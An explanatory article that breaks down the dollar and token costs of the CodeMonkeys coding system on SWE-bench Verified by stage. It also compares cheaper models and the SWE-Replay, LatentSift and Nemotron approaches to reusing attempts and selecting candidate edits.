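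Anthropic gave no dollar cost, but Princeton University's HAL leaderboard lists a run of the same model version that resolved 38.00% of the issues for $67.09. CodeMonkeys cost 34 times as much and resolved 97 more issues. The comparison is rough because the software around the model also affects the score and the price.

### Where the money went

Running CodeMonkeys on all 500 issues cost $2,291.90, or about $4.58 per issue and $7.99 per resolved issue. The table breaks down the cost by stage and type of expense.

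| Stage | New input | Output | Cache reads | Cache writes | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File scan (Qwen) | – | – | – | – | $334.02 | 14.6% |
| File ranking | $0.00 | $11.92 | $1.10 | $6.90 | $19.92 | 0.9% |
| Writing tests | $10.60 | $295.15 | $21.60 | $112.64 | $439.99 | 19.2% |
| Writing edits | $14.67 | $353.95 | $636.82 | $360.58 | $1,366.02 | 59.6% |
| Selection | $0.52 | $51.12 | $15.17 | $65.14 | $131.95 | 5.8% |
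| **Total** | **$25.79** | **$712.14** | **$674.69** | **$545.26** | **$2,291.90** | **100%** |

The cache columns refer to prompt caching. Each turn is a separate request to Claude, and the system has to resend the issue, the code files and the whole conversation every time. As Brown explains, a language model turns each token into internal values that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same text, the values for that text are the same, so the provider can store them after the first request and load them for the next.

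Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens for ordinary input, $3.75 for input that it also stored in the cache, $0.30 for input that it loaded from the cache, and $15 for output. Storing a passage therefore saves money as soon as the model reads it a second time. For the average issue, with 74,570 tokens of code, the first reading cost about 28 cents and each later one about two cents.

Rereading was the largest expense in the editing stage, even at a tenth of the normal price. It cost $636.82, or 47% of the stage's total. At $0.30 per million tokens, that pays for about 2.1 billion tokens, or about 425,000 per attempt, which is nearly six times the average amount of code. The model reread about 90 tokens for every token it wrote in this stage.

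By the same arithmetic, the model wrote about 20 million tokens for the tests and 24 million for the edits, but the edits cost three times as much. Over 90% of the difference came from cache reads and writes. The testing loop leaves out the code files, so the model had far less to reread.

Caching also made the design affordable. The ten attempts on an issue all start with the same code files, so one attempt can load text that another has already stored. If Anthropic had charged the ordinary input price for every token CodeMonkeys stored or reloaded, the total would have been about $8,300.

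### What the last nine attempts cost

The table also allows a rough estimate of the cost of parallel scaling. A version with one attempt per issue would still need $354 for the scan and the ranking, but only about a tenth of the spending on tests and edits, or $181, and nothing for selection. The total would be about $535 for an average of 229 resolved issues. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because the cost of caching the code would no longer be shared across attempts.

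The other nine attempts and selection cost roughly $1,750 and raised the number of resolved issues by 58. Each additional issue cost about $30, compared with a little over $2 per issue for the one-attempt version.

Another ten attempts would probably add even less. Fitting the curve from *Large Language Monkeys* to the share of issues with a correct candidate, 45.8% after one attempt and 69.8% after ten, gives about 75% after twenty. The extra attempts would find correct candidates for 27 more issues and cost about $1,800 in tests and edits, but the selector would miss some of those candidates. This forecast uses only two points, and the benchmark's faulty tests could flatten the curve sooner.

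### The price of reading every file

Sharing the scan among ten attempts kept its cost to $334. Repeating it for each attempt would have cost about $3,340, more than everything else in the system combined. Using a cheap model mattered just as much, because reading the same files once at Claude's ordinary input price would have cost nearly $4,000.

The $334.02 is an estimate, because the group ran Qwen on its own hardware. Ehrlich and colleagues started from the theoretical speed of a machine with eight Nvidia L40S processors and assumed that the scan used 20% of it. They also assumed that processing one token takes two arithmetic operations for each of the model's 32 billion parameters. This gives 9,051 tokens per second:

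(0.2 × 2,896.4 × 10¹² operations per second) ÷ (2 × 32 × 10⁹ operations per token) ≈ 9,051 tokens per second

At that speed, the scan of 1.32 billion tokens takes 40.5 hours. Renting such a machine cost $8.24 an hour, which puts the scan at about $334. That total depends on the 20% figure. The scan would have cost $668 at 10% and $167 at 40%.

The number of tokens is also uncertain. The paper's main text gives an average of 2.94 million tokens per issue, but the total of 1.32 billion in its appendix implies an average of 2.64 million. Brown's thesis repeats both figures. Using the higher average would add about $38 to the cost of the scan, less than 2% of the total cost.

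### A cheaper model

Ehrlich and colleagues also tried replacing Claude with DeepSeek-V3, an open model whose API cost less than a tenth as much. They reran the test and edit loops on 100 randomly chosen issues, using the files already selected for each issue. With voting by generated tests, Claude scored 45.74% and DeepSeek's best score was 6.02 points lower. DeepSeek's coverage was still rising at the largest setting tested.

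A sample of 100 issues is too small to measure these scores precisely. The 95% margin of error on Claude's 45.74% is about ten points either way. Claude's voting score on all 500 issues was 53.0%, so this sample was probably harder than average. The gap between the models is more reliable than either score because both were tested on the same issues. Even so, if they had different results on 20 of the 100 issues, the margin of error on the gap would be about nine points, so DeepSeek might be nearly as good as Claude on this task or much worse.

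For the cost of ten attempts with Claude, a developer could run more than a hundred with DeepSeek. The hard part would then be selection, because the system would have to find the correct edits among many more candidates, which would be worse on average.

A cheaper model would also change which stage costs the most. Claude cost CodeMonkeys $1,958. If DeepSeek had used the same number of tokens at a tenth of each price, this cost would have fallen to about $196, making the $334 file scan the largest expense. A developer using such a model would have more reason to look for a cheaper way to find the files.

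### Reusing earlier attempts

CodeMonkeys shares the chosen files among its attempts but starts each test and edit afresh. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reduces this kind of repetition by letting an attempt continue from the middle of an earlier one. It targets agents that explore the codebase themselves and would otherwise have to repeat the search for relevant files in each new attempt.

The system makes its first attempt from scratch. Each of the other nine is equally likely to start from scratch or resume an earlier attempt. The system never resumes an attempt whose final edit broke the project's existing tests. Among the rest, it favours points where the model had looked at an unusual set of files, and then steps where the model had reasoned at length, measured by the number of paragraphs. It restores the code to its state just before the chosen step, and the model takes a new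 step from there.

Ding and Zhang tested this on SWE-bench Verified in five combinations of three models and two agent programs. Compared with ten fresh attempts, costs fell by 11.1% to 17.4% and scores rose by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. The largest saving was with Gemini 3 Pro, from $2.88 to $2.38 per issue, while the score went from 75.4% to 75.6%, a difference of one issue. The savings are modest partly because about half of the later attempts still start from scratch, and the resumed ones still have to run every step after the branch. On SWE-bench Pro, the saving was only 3.1%.

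The method for choosing a step also has to be cheap. In a test on 50 issues, Ding and Zhang had a language model rate the steps instead of using the simple rules. The ratings cost $1.87 per issue, more than the $1.44 spent on the attempts themselves. The system resolved 54% of the issues with the ratings, compared with 60% with the rules. The difference is only three issues, but the extra cost brought no visible benefit.

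### When checking costs more than writing

Selection took up only 5.8% of the CodeMonkeys budget. Voting needs no further model calls once the tests exist, and the final selection loop reads three short diffs and the files they change, without the full records of the attempts. Selection also relies on the tests, and including their full cost would raise its share to 25%. That figure is too high, though, because the model also used the tests to improve its edits.

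Other systems use much more compute for selection. In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined the open coding model DeepSWE-Preview with 16 candidates per issue. Generating the candidates used about 850,000 tokens per issue, and choosing among them used about 1,050,000. Most of the selection tokens went to the first step, in which a trained model reads the full record of every attempt and discards half of them. The remaining candidates then go through the project's existing tests and a set of generated tests, as in *R2E-Gym*'s hybrid method.

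LatentSift replaces that first reading with the internal numerical states that the coding model has already computed for its reasoning, its commands and the results it receives. It compares these with stored states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed attempts on other codebases. It combines this comparison with a small trained scorer and keeps the half of the candidates that look most promising. A trained model then reads only the records of those candidates.

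This cut the tokens used for selection by 62.1% and scored 60.06%, compared with 59.26% for the original method. On two other agents, it cut the tokens by about half and scored the same or slightly higher. The method needs access to the model's internal states, so an outside developer couldn't use it with Claude through Anthropic's API. Token counts also don't translate directly into money, because reading a token usually costs much less than writing one.

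### A small gain from a strong model

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a more recent result for parallel scaling. Several copies of the Nemotron 3.5 Super model attempt each task independently, then the same model compares the full records of their attempts in pairs and picks one. It evaluates each pair on three criteria in both orders, for a total of six evaluations per pair. Three candidates form three pairs, so choosing among them takes 18 evaluations.

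On SWE-bench Verified, all this raised the score by only 1.1 points, which is five or six issues. The next table compares that result with those on four of the other five benchmarks NVIDIA tested. The starting scores for the three SWE-bench sets come from NVIDIA's main evaluation, which also averaged three runs.

| Benchmark | Task | Candidates | Starting score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
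| SWE-bench Verified | Python issues | 3 | 71.1% | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Issues in several languages | 3 | 67.7% | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder issues | 3 | 51.8% | 2.4 |
| BrowseComp | Finding facts on the web | 3 | 71.5% | 8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 5 | 62.7% | 9.2 |

CodeMonkeys gained 11.6 points, but it started at 45.8% and had ten candidates. Nemotron had less room to improve and fewer chances to find a correct edit. These differences don't fully explain Nemotron's small gain, because BrowseComp had almost the same starting score and the same number of candidates, yet gained more than seven times as much. Selection there recovered about 70% of the gap between an average attempt and the best of three.

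Nemotron's three attempts at a SWE-bench issue may usually all succeed or all fail, which would leave the selector little to choose between. Faulty hidden tests would contribute to this, since a test that requires a function name the issue doesn't mention is likely to reject all three edits. Alternatively, correct edits may often have been available, but the model failed to recognise them. Coverage, the share of issues that at least one of the three attempts solves, would distinguish these explanations, but NVIDIA's report doesn't give it for SWE-bench Verified.
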